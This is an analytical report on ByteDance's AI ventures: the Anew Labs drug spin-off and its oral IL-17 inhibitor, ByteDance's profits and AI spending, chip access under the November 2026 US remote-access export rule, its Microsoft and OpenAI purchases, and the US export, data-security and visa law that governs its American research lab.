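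People familiar with the separation told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which published the original version of Cheng's article, that ByteDance wanted a structure better suited to the drug business and more attractive to leading scientists. An internet company can often tell within weeks whether a new feature works, but a drug company may wait ten years to learn whether it chose the right target. Outside investors also share the cost if the target was wrong.

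### The September funding

In September Anew raised $290 million from outside investors. *ByteDance's AI drug unit Anew Labs raises $290M at $1.5B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the deal. HSG (formerly Sequoia China), IDG Capital and Hillhouse led the investment. Other investors included a state-backed Shanghai fund and the pharmaceutical company Sino Biopharmaceutical. ByteDance kept 56% of Anew.

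*字节拆出一家AI制药公司，首轮融资2.9亿美元，估值15亿美元* reports that the $1.5 billion valuation includes the new money (吕, 2026), so the new investors' $290 million should have bought about 19% of Anew. But 虎嗅网's September commentary says ByteDance gave up 44% for the $290 million, which would value Anew at only about $660 million. If the $1.5 billion valuation and the 44% are both right, somebody else holds the remaining 25%. Employees could own some of it, but the reports do not say.

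### The IL-17 inhibitor

Anew has four drug candidates. The most advanced one publicly described, AN-5162, blocks IL-17, a family of signalling proteins that contribute to psoriasis and other autoimmune diseases. Antibody drugs such as Novartis's secukinumab also block IL-17 and bring in billions of dollars a year, but patients have to inject them. Anew wants to replace the injection with a pill.

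Antibodies are large enough to cover the broad, fairly flat surface where IL-17 meets its receptor. A pill usually needs a much smaller molecule, which has to fit into a pocket. IL-17 also comes in three relevant pairs: two A proteins, one A and one F, or two F proteins (FF). The FF pair has no obvious pocket, and many researchers thought a small molecule could not block it.

Li (2026) described Anew's solution in *First Oral Small-molecule Inhibitors Designed by Generative AI Achieve Biologics-Like Pan-Inhibition*, presented at an immunology conference in Boston on 16 April. The team used AI to look for cryptic pockets, hollows that open only when a protein changes shape. It then generated compounds to fit the FF pocket and used physics calculations to predict which changes would make them bind more tightly. The compounds' potency rose about 200-fold in six months.

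If potency is proportional to binding strength, a 200-fold gain in potency corresponds to about 3.1 kilocalories per mole of binding energy (*RT* ln 200 at room temperature). Even good calculations of binding energy are often wrong by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which changes the predicted binding strength by a factor of about five. The team therefore probably reached the 200-fold gain through several rounds of calculation and laboratory testing.

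In tests on cells, the main compound blocked both IL-17A and IL-17F about as well as known antibodies. Animals absorbed a related compound well when they swallowed it, and at higher doses it matched an antibody's effect in an animal test. The results are encouraging for an early drug, but they come from a company conference talk, and nobody had tested the compound in people.

Anew's claim to be first depends on blocking both IL-17A and IL-17F. Ascletis, a Hong Kong company, is ahead of Anew in testing an oral IL-17 drug, though its drug may be narrower. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the drug, ASC50, is already in a phase I trial in the United States. Ascletis also used AI to help design it, and found no serious side effects in the first results, which included 46 healthy volunteers. Several larger companies are working on pills too, but 虎嗅网's September commentary describes their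 compounds as limited to IL-17A.

According to the same commentary, Anew planned to apply to begin human trials in the fourth quarter of 2026. There is no confirmation that it has filed. In October the Economic Observer reported that the drug was still in lead optimisation, in which chemists adjust a promising compound. Li had described the same work in an April talk, including studies of how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and whether it is toxic.

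A company normally has to finish this stage, choose a final compound and complete formal animal safety studies before it can apply. The safety studies alone often take months, so an application by the end of December looks unlikely unless Anew is further along than the October article suggests.

Even less is publicly known about the other three candidates. One is aimed at IL-4R, a target for eczema, and Anew has not disclosed the targets of the remaining two. *从谷歌到字节，每个大厂，终将拥有一家药厂* (锦缎, 2026), a commentary on the news site 凤凰网, reports that the four candidates include antibodies and ring-shaped protein fragments as well as small molecules. Anew also has a broader design model, AnewOmni, trained on more than five million molecular complexes. In a March preprint, its researchers reported success rates of 23 to 75% in laboratory tests on KRAS G12D, a cancer target, and PCSK9, which affects cholesterol.

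### Whether Anew is worth $1.5 billion

In the title of its September commentary, 虎嗅网 objected that Anew had no drugs in clinical trials when investors valued it at $1.5 billion. Anew also had no licensing deals. 锦缎 estimates that four drugs at this stage would normally be worth $500 million at most, which leaves $1 billion of the valuation for the technology and ByteDance's name. Zhao Yu, a co-founder of a competing AI drug company, told the Economic Observer that he couldn't understand the price and thought much of it came from having a famous parent company.

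Investors have valued other AI drug companies in much the same way. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May without a drug in trials, while Insilico Medicine, which has taken one into phase III, raised much less when it went public. An investor in Anew argued that $290 million was modest for a company that had to compete worldwide. Investors are paying for a technology that might produce many drugs, so they worry less about whether any one of them has reached patients.

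That argument works only if the technology improves the odds. If all four of Anew's drugs reached human trials and each had the usual 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even that is optimistic, because some of the four will probably never reach trials. 锦缎 cites the software company Schrödinger as a warning. It was once worth $8 billion as a drug discovery platform and is now worth about as much as Anew.

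Anew may not have enough biology to go with its computing. The company sends all its laboratory work to contractors, according to 虎嗅网's September commentary. This saves money on buildings and equipment, but Anew's models can learn from failed experiments only if the contractors send back detailed results. Those results are especially valuable because public databases contain few failed experiments.

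The founder of 角井生物, an AI drug company that has used ByteDance's protein models since 2024, told the Economic Observer that the algorithms compare well with the best foreign ones. But he thought Anew now needed an experienced drug developer more than additional computing power. He pointed to 华深智药, a Chinese company whose algorithms he considers unremarkable, but which signed several large deals after hiring a veteran research chief to run its drug programmes. Anew's scientific advisers include former senior scientists from Amgen and Innovent, but advisers do not usually make the day-to-day decisions about which drugs to continue.

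### What happened to the American science jobs

The separation divided the work that Seed had advertised in Seattle and San Jose between Seed and Anew. For example, ByteDance's San Jose posting for a science models researcher included work with the drug discovery team, which now belongs to Anew. No source reports which American employees moved to Anew, stayed at Seed or left, or how many of Anew's roughly 50 core staff are American.

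Reports disagree on where Anew's American office is. 吕 and 锦缎 place it in San Francisco, while The Next Web and the Economic Observer say San Jose. The two cities are about 50 miles apart, and some reporters may be using the better-known name for the whole area. If the office is in San Jose, Seed's scientists there could have changed employers without moving. None of the four mentions an office in Seattle, where ByteDance advertised the computational biology job and the PXDesign team was also recruiting. A scientist in Seattle who joined Anew might have had to relocate or work remotely.

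ByteDance Seed was still recruiting scientists in the United States in October 2026, when its *AI for Science* web page featured four positions for PhD students and new graduates starting in 2027. A job and an internship in quantum chemistry were in San Jose, and a job and an internship in molecular dynamics were in Seattle. Quantum chemistry calculates how electrons behave in a molecule or material. Both fields can help with drug design, but they are also useful for batteries, catalysts and other materials. The page's selected papers were about unusual electronic materials and chemical reactions on surfaces.

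None of the four featured positions was in biology, which suggests that Seed's American science recruitment has shifted towards physics and chemistry. The evidence is limited, because the page linked to more positions. The page still named biological models as one of the group's three main subjects and presented Protenix as its latest advance, although Cheng had reported that the structure prediction team had joined Liu's. Either Seed had kept some of the biology work or it had not updated the page.

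## The money and computing power behind the team

ByteDance can easily afford a hundred American researchers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $120 billion, roughly 30% more than a year earlier, and its net profit was about $20 billion, according to three people who know the results, cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Meta's revenue for the same six months was $117 billion, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*.

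ByteDance's profit fell by a single-digit percentage while its revenue grew. The company kept about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, compared with 22 to 24 cents a year earlier. 董 blames the fall mainly on AI spending.

### How much ByteDance earned in 2025

Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit seem to contradict each other. 董 puts net profit at $42 billion, up 27%, on revenue of about $200 billion. But Lv (April 2026) reported in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* that profit had fallen by more than 70%.

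Both can be right because they measure different things. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, explained the difference in a post quoted in The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. The 70% fall is in net profit under International Financial Reporting Standards, which includes changes in the value of preferred stock and the cost of share options. Without those items, Li said, profit grew.

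Preferred stock can have this effect because private companies often sell investors shares with a right to convert them into ordinary shares or get their money back. Accounting rules usually treat such shares as a debt, measured at their current value. Suppose investors hold $50 billion of them and the company's value rises by 40%. The debt grows by $20 billion, and the company records a $20 billion loss even though it has paid nobody.

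董's figures imply a 2024 profit of about $33 billion, so a fall of more than 70% would leave less than $10 billion. If both measures started from the same $33 billion, preferred stock and options account for more than $32 billion of the difference between them in 2025.

Li works for ByteDance and had a reason to play down the bad news, but the $42 billion figure came from The Information's own sources and supports the claim that profit grew. AI did have some effect, but the April headlines that blamed it for the whole fall were probably wrong. Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, reports heavy spending on chips, models and computing infrastructure in the second half of the year. Li conceded that the operating profit margin had dipped slightly in those months, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), and also blamed slower growth in online shopping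 in China.

Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported profits of about $40 billion for the first three quarters alone. If the full year came to $42 billion on the same measure, ByteDance would have earned only about $2 billion in the last quarter, much worse than a slight dip. Bloomberg's sources probably left out some costs that The Information's sources included.

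Estimates of 2025 revenue also differ. On its *ByteDance* page, the research firm Sacra estimates $186 billion, up 20%. The regional figures fit 董's $200 billion better. Sales in China grew by nearly 20%, and sales abroad, a quarter of the total in 2024, grew by nearly 50%. Together, these imply growth of about 27%, close to the 29% that 董 reports.

### The AI budget

Sacra puts ByteDance's early AI budget for 2026 at about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion). In May ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for the year by at least 25% (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Capital spending is money for things that last several years, such as chips and data centres. If the increase applied to the budget above, the new total is at least 200 billion yuan, or about $29 billion.

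Part of the increase will cover higher memory chip prices rather than add computing power. The total probably understates what ByteDance spends on computing, since a company that rents chips usually counts the rent as a running cost.

To help pay for all this, ByteDance took out a bank loan of about $30 billion, the largest in its history. Dong expects some of the money to go into AI infrastructure. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so ByteDance's 2026 purchases will keep reducing its profits for some time.

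### Three ways to get chips

ByteDance has pursued all three options a Chinese company has for getting chips: buying American ones with the U.S. government's permission, using Chinese ones, and renting American ones in another country.

American suppliers need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country. Sacra mentions a possible ByteDance purchase of 20,000 Nvidia H200s, a 2024 chip well behind Nvidia's best. The supply is hard to plan around because it depends on the Chinese government as well as the American one. The Manila Times reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had obtained Beijing's approval for H200 sales.

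Feng reports that ByteDance is devoting a larger share of its budget to Chinese-made chips, partly to reduce this risk and partly because Beijing wants companies to buy them. ByteDance is also designing its own chips for inference (running finished models), according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Inference is an easier place to start than training because a chatbot can answer millions of users on many separate groups of chips, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

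Even if ByteDance designs its own chips, it will still depend on foreigners if a foreign factory has to make them. American rules require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data centre chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the US government reduced the ways factories can show this for chips designed by companies with Chinese parents. 董 does not say who will manufacture ByteDance's chips, so it is unclear how much these rules affect the project.

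Renting has been the quickest way to get the newest hardware. A data centre in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips, and engineers in Beijing use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. Lending to such projects in Southeast Asia grew from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

### The rules in force in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acted against renting remote access to advanced chips with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips.

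The main rules are now these:

- Suppliers still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever those companies operate.
- They also need one to send chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies. The agency decides these applications case by case.
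- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips whoever the customer is, because the agency sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.
- A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies on this scale must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

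According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and the limit is about 758 such chips. That is less than 4% of the 20,000 that ByteDance may have wanted to buy. The agency adds together sites that are networked to operate as one, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the limit.

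The data centre rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that social media companies and online shops use to choose what each person sees. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips to select videos for TikTok, but above the threshold it needs a licence to use them to train Seed's models. The same chips can often do either job, and the rule also covers a change of use after delivery, so a data centre's owner will need to know what its customer is running. Customers are usually reluctant to reveal this.

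The government has also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a never-enforced worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Companies can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the threshold and calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier deals "contestable".

### The Aolani loan

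The rule quickly affected Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing. It had recently begun inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026). ByteDance was going to use the chips remotely. In such deals, the customer's rent normally repays the banks.

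The government announced the rule on Monday 16 November, and work on the loan had stopped within two days. Bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining, because they feared breaking the new restrictions. The Singapore bank DBS, which was arranging the loan, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its lenders to complete the project in line with the rule.

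The bankers had good reason to worry. Aolani now needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and probably also because of who will use them. Even if each installed chip cost $100,000, a deliberately high estimate, $480 million would buy 4,800 chips, more than six times the limit for H200s. Without the licence, Aolani would have no chips to rent to ByteDance, and so no rental income to repay the loan.

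Other projects had the same problem. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, cites Bloomberg in counting four affected loans worth $7.8 billion, including one of $6.6 billion to Bridge Data Centres. Nobody had reported a cancellation by late November, although some bankers privately called the Aolani loan dead. 中财网 reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

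In early December, more lenders were asking borrowers to prove they held American export licences before drawing money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Nvidia had also suspended server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). These reports are about new capacity, so ByteDance can presumably keep using the chips it already rents, at least until the February deadline.

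### OpenAI's models through Microsoft

ByteDance also pays to use American AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, it has generally held that position in recent years and was on track in June to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Most of that money is for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI does not sell to companies in China, citing fears of theft and harmful use. Microsoft has the right to resell OpenAI's technology through its Azure cloud and sets its own policy on China. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent are significant customers too.

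On 18 November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend roughly $500 million more, mainly on OpenAI's models. 吕 (2026) wrote in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* that the two companies had not completed the deal as of the next day, and put ByteDance's existing spending at nearly $1 billion a year.

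OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies were distilling its models. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) points out that the original story does not accuse ByteDance of this. An October report named two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to 吕, Microsoft believes ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks such as software development.

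That is plausible for a company with tens of thousands of programmers, and ByteDance's leaders have rejected distillation even if it means falling behind. But the size of the contract isn't enough to tell whether ByteDance has kept to that policy. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 5 trillion tokens of answers would cost $50 million, about 5% of a year's spending with Microsoft, so a customer could buy enough text to train on and still spend most of its money on something else. Checking would require records of what ByteDance asked and what it did with the answers.

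The House committee on competition with China responded to the talks the same day by asking Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing, according to its press release, Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Its chairman, John Moolenaar, objected that Microsoft has important Pentagon contracts and said American technology companies "should not be playing both sides". His complaint would apply even if ByteDance never trained its own models on the answers from OpenAI's models, because a Chinese competitor would still benefit if they helped its programmers work faster.

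### Salaries beside computing

Spending on American salaries is tiny by comparison. ByteDance would pay 100 language model researchers in San Jose $34.7 million a year in base salary at the midpoint of its April pay range.

| Sum | Amount | Years of base pay for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | About $30 billion | About 860 |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | At least $29 billion | At least 830 |
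| Net profit, first half of 2026 | About $20 billion | About 580 |
| Yearly spending with Microsoft | About $1 billion | 29 |
| Additional Microsoft deal under discussion | About $500 million | 14 |
| Aolani loan | $480 million | 14 |

Shares and bonuses would raise staff costs, perhaps by a lot. But even if each of the hundred staff received $1 million a year in total, their combined pay would be about 0.3% of the capital budget.

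This helps explain why AI companies will pay so much for a good researcher. Suppose a quarter of ByteDance's capital spending, about $7 billion, went on computing for Seed. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1% less computing would save around $70 million, twice the base pay of the whole group. But a company that cannot get enough chips gets less out of the people it hires, because they wait longer to test their ideas.

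It is not known which computers Seed's American staff use. The reports on the Aolani loan do not say which ByteDance employees would have used the Malaysian chips, and the job postings do not name any data centres. The training engineers in Seattle share on-call shifts with colleagues abroad, which suggests they maintain machines used by several offices, but this does not show where those machines are.

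ByteDance may still be able to rent advanced chips in the United States, for its American researchers or for those in Beijing, because the November rule does not seem to cover chips that an American data centre buys and keeps in the country. The rule controls exports, as well as transfers within foreign countries.

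## American law and the objections in Congress

No general law stops a Chinese-owned company from employing people in the United States. Federal law does restrict some things the company might do there, such as distributing apps, sending certain technology abroad and obtaining Americans' personal data. ByteDance also avoids the usual review of foreign investment by hiring its own team, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, mainly examines foreign purchases of existing American businesses.

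### The 2024 app law

The law most closely tied to ByteDance is the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024. Its text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), a ban on certain data sales that Congress passed the same day. Supporters of the app bill argued in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* that hostile countries could use apps they control to collect data on Americans, spy and spread propaganda.

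Under the Act, an app store may not distribute or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States, and a hosting company may not help keep one running. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who gained access because of the violation. For TikTok, with about 170 million American users, that could come to $850 billion.

The Act has no clause on employment or research, and a research lab is neither an app nor a host, but the Act could still limit how ByteDance uses the lab's work. For most foreign companies, the Act applies only to services with more than a million monthly users, and only after the president finds a significant threat to national security. Neither condition applies to ByteDance, because Congress named it in the text, and the definition covers any website or app the company operates. Read literally, that includes the chatbot Dola and the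 careers page where Bloomberg found the jobs. Seed's researchers could therefore lawfully build a model in San Jose that an American app store could not lawfully offer in a ByteDance app. The Act poses no risk to applicants, since it rules out enforcement against individual users.

### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the president to find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that its American operations have no "operational relationship" with their former affiliates. Such a relationship includes cooperating on a recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data. A 20% stake counts as control, which explains why ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture.

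President Trump approved the plan on 25 September 2025 in *Executive Order 14352*, which suspended enforcement for 120 days. The deal closed one day before the suspension ended. The order covers TikTok, CapCut, Lemon8 and any other app or website that the venture operates.

According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture protects American users' data, retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data, moderates content and checks the apps' source code. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, while Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each own 15%.

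ByteDance also kept much of the business. Its wholly owned TikTok companies in the United States still run advertising, marketing and online shopping, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV* describes these as the app's main sources of revenue and adds that ByteDance owns the algorithm and charges the venture for using it. According to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), the January announcement left the ownership of the algorithm less clear. Fortune (2026) suggests that the venture's limited duties may explain its price of roughly $14 billion, which was surprisingly low for an app with TikTok's American audience.

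The deal left Seed with ByteDance but restricts what Seed can do for American TikTok. If researchers in San Jose helped run the app's recommendation algorithm, or trained a chatbot on its users' data under an agreement with the venture, they would create a relationship that the Act forbids.

Seed's video model, Seedance, is a harder case. CapCut, one of the apps Trump's order covers, offers it to Americans. Supplying a video model is not one of the Act's two examples, but those examples are not a complete list. The order does not address generative models.

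### A researcher with three things to send

If a Seed researcher in San Jose who works on biological models wanted to give colleagues in Beijing a method from a published paper, some unpublished training code, and genetic data from 5,000 American volunteers, each would fall under different rules.

The main American export regulations are issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a section of those regulations, exempts the results of fundamental research if they are intended for publication. Research is "fundamental" if scientists normally publish results of that kind and the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons. It need not be theoretical, and work at a company can qualify.

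The researcher doesn't have to wait for the paper to come out, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) counts manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors and journal reviewers as published material if the aim is publication. The exemption has two main limits. Some encryption code stays controlled even after publication, and the exemption does not cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research, such as a confidential chip design.

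### The unpublished code

If ByteDance decides to keep the training code secret, the research exemption no longer applies. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending the code out of the country "in any manner" is an export, whatever the colleague's nationality.

Showing source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also be an export, known as a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15* counts conversations and visual inspection as ways of releasing technology. The researcher could therefore make an export by explaining the code on a video call to Beijing or by showing it to a Chinese citizen at the next desk. That colleague's immigration status matters because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees.

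These rules appear to be current. BIS's website gives the January 2025 wording as the regulation in force, and a copy of § 734.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in February 2026 has the same definition.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the technology is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Ordinary machine learning code is generally not on the government's list of specially controlled technology, and companies can usually send it to a civilian business in China without a licence. So the researcher can probably send the code, even though it may be worth far more to ByteDance than the published paper. The AI Diffusion Rule, now abolished, would have controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

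Some of Seed's other work is closer to the legal limits. ByteDance is designing its own AI chips, and the technology for developing advanced chips is subject to much stricter controls. Seed's new safety researchers are supposed to test whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and detailed production methods for some of those agents also need a licence. Americans also face restrictions on helping China's military intelligence services, even with technology that normally needs no licence.

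If the researcher's code came from a previous job at an American company, trade secret law might be a bigger concern than export law. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI for ByteDance and use skills learned at OpenAI. But taking OpenAI's files could violate trade secret law. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The case did not involve ByteDance, but the same laws would apply to its recruits.

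In practice, it is hard to separate skills from secrets. A researcher who remembers that an expensive training method failed can save a new employer months of work without copying any files. Courts can order the return of documents much more easily than they can stop someone from avoiding a known mistake.

### The genetic data

The researcher is most likely to break the law by sharing the genetic data. A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 restricts transactions that give China and several other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. For human genomic data, the rule applies to data on more than 100 Americans within 12 months. The 5,000 volunteers far exceed that threshold, and removing their names would not exempt the data, because the rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

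ByteDance's American subsidiary and everyone who works in the San Jose office must obey the rule. Their colleagues in Beijing count as "covered persons" because they live in China and work for a company based there. The rule applies to data brokerage, which includes licensing data, and to agreements with suppliers, employees and investors. A company can often make one of these agreements if it meets federal security requirements, but not if the agreement involves bulk genomic data. According to Silver Lake, the TikTok joint venture promises to follow those requirements.

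Companies can share data within a corporate group for routine administration such as payroll, but research does not fit that exemption. ByteDance might argue that colleagues swapping files have not made any of the four kinds of arrangement, but this would be risky. In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American subsidiary of a company in a restricted country trains a chatbot on Americans' sensitive data and licenses it to the parent. If the chatbot can reproduce the data, the licence can break the rule.

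The rule exempts federally funded projects, some clinical research, and data that is already lawfully available in open public collections. If the volunteers had agreed to put their genomes in such a collection, the colleagues in Beijing could download them.

How the lab obtained the data may be an earlier problem. The U.S. Code forbids data brokers to sell, license or otherwise give identifiable sensitive information about Americans, including genetic information, to companies that a foreign adversary controls. A broker could not sell identifiable genetic records to a ByteDance lab in San Jose even if the lab promised never to send them to China. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this ban against the broker. Volunteers could still give their data to the lab directly.

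The export and data rules classify a Chinese citizen working in the United States on a visa differently. The deemed-export rules count that employee as a foreign person, so showing them controlled source code is treated as an export to China. The Justice Department's data rule normally counts anyone in the United States as a U.S. person, so the same employee could analyse the genomes in San Jose but could not send them to Beijing.

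Most of Seed's published biology research does not raise this problem. Protenix and SeedFold are trained mainly on protein structures and sequences, which do not describe identifiable patients. Research that looks for drug targets in human genetic data would be much more likely to raise it.

### Work visas

Companies with Chinese owners can sponsor workers for the main American work visas. ByteDance's American subsidiary can sponsor a foreign graduate for an H-1B, the standard visa for specialised jobs, under broadly the same conditions as an American company. The government limits new H-1Bs for ordinary employers to 85,000 a year and holds a lottery because demand usually exceeds that number. From 2026 the lottery favours jobs that pay well for their occupation and area, which should help ByteDance, given the salaries Seed offers.

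In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The order was to last for 12 months unless he extended it. The payment generally did not apply to foreign students already in the country who were switching to a work visa, so it gave companies a reason to recruit from American universities. Foreign science graduates can also work for up to three years on their student status before they need another visa.

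ByteDance has other visa options for experienced people. It can transfer some managers and specialists from its offices abroad on an L-1 visa if they have worked for the company for at least a year. It can also sponsor a leading scientist for an O-1, the visa for extraordinary ability.

For all three visas, the employer must certify whether it needs an export licence to let the worker see its technology. A Chinese citizen could therefore have a valid visa for a job at Seed but not be allowed to see certain chip designs. American law also limits discrimination by national origin and citizenship, so ByteDance cannot simply reject foreign-born applicants to avoid the paperwork.

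Seed pays partly in shares, which American law also allows. Treasury rules from January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, but exempt shares that employees receive as pay.

### China's limits on sharing

China restricts technology exports too. In August 2020, when Trump first tried to force a sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology and some speech and AI interface technologies to the list of technologies that need a government licence for export. An engineer in Beijing might therefore need permission to send recommendation code to San Jose, even if an American colleague there needed none to send language model code to Beijing. China also limits foreign access to genetic data on its population.

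Travel is less predictable, because the known restrictions are mostly informal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports.

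Neither report was about ByteDance's American employees or described a published law. But Seed works across both countries. If senior staff in Beijing cannot visit San Jose, the two offices have to do more of their work through video calls and shared code, the forms of contact that export officials find hardest to observe.

### Who has objected, and to what

Members of Congress have criticised ByteDance for years, but rarely for its American research jobs. The three people whose remarks come closest to that subject were discussing other matters.

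Senator Ricketts's remarks about talent came two months before Bloomberg's story, but they apply well to the job postings. In The Star's reprint of the story, he describes the alternative to American leadership as "a China-led AI order" that would spread authoritarian values. On that view, the harm comes from a Chinese company having better researchers, and it hardly matters whether ByteDance obeys every export rule.

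Aaron Bartnick, a technology policy official in the Biden White House, told Bloomberg that ByteDance had computing power, data, money and "the explicit support of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and that its rise should surprise nobody. Bloomberg does not quote him as saying that the government should stop the company from recruiting.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the harshest accusation when he objected to Microsoft's talks with ByteDance. He said in a committee press release that ByteDance "works hand-in-hand with the Chinese Communist Party". Moolenaar did not mention the San Jose lab, though someone who believes his accusation would probably dislike it too.

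ByteDance's best-known denials are about data collection and propaganda on TikTok, so they do not address these points. A researcher in San Jose could improve a language model without ever seeing a TikTok user's data, so Ricketts could still be worried even if the denials were true.

The Chinese government has responded more broadly in a related dispute that was not about recruitment. After American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and said that China respected intellectual property, Broadband Breakfast reported.

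### The argument about recruitment itself

The strongest objection to the American jobs is that employees can share knowledge that the export rules do not cover. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) listed the poaching of talented people among the ways China acquires American technology, and gave the example of Thousand Talents, a Chinese state programme that recruited scientists from abroad. ByteDance's openly advertised jobs are different, since the employees stay in California and work for a private company. But the company could still send a method from San Jose to Beijing in an afternoon, usually without needing a licence.

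Critics also point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. ByteDance can promise to resist an improper request, but an American employee has no good way to check whether its Beijing office could keep that promise. This is a reason to worry about any sensitive material the office holds, whether from an American or a Chinese employee.

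The recruitment does benefit the researchers, who gain a choice of employer and, often, higher pay. They spend their salaries and pay tax in the United States. They also remain subject to American courts, and American companies can still recruit them, as Meta has done with many people from TikTok. American companies can also use some of Seed's work, such as Protenix, for free.

American companies have long recruited researchers in China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 that produced good research for the company, and many of its former employees became leaders in Chinese technology. If the pattern holds in San Jose, some of the people ByteDance trains there will later work for American companies or start their own.

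The evidence is weak for the claim, sometimes made by defenders of foreign employers, that a ban would only drive the researchers to China. Few foreigners have been willing to move to China, and many Chinese researchers have settled in the United States. A ban would probably prevent ByteDance from employing most people who insist on living in California, though the company could offer some of them jobs in Singapore.

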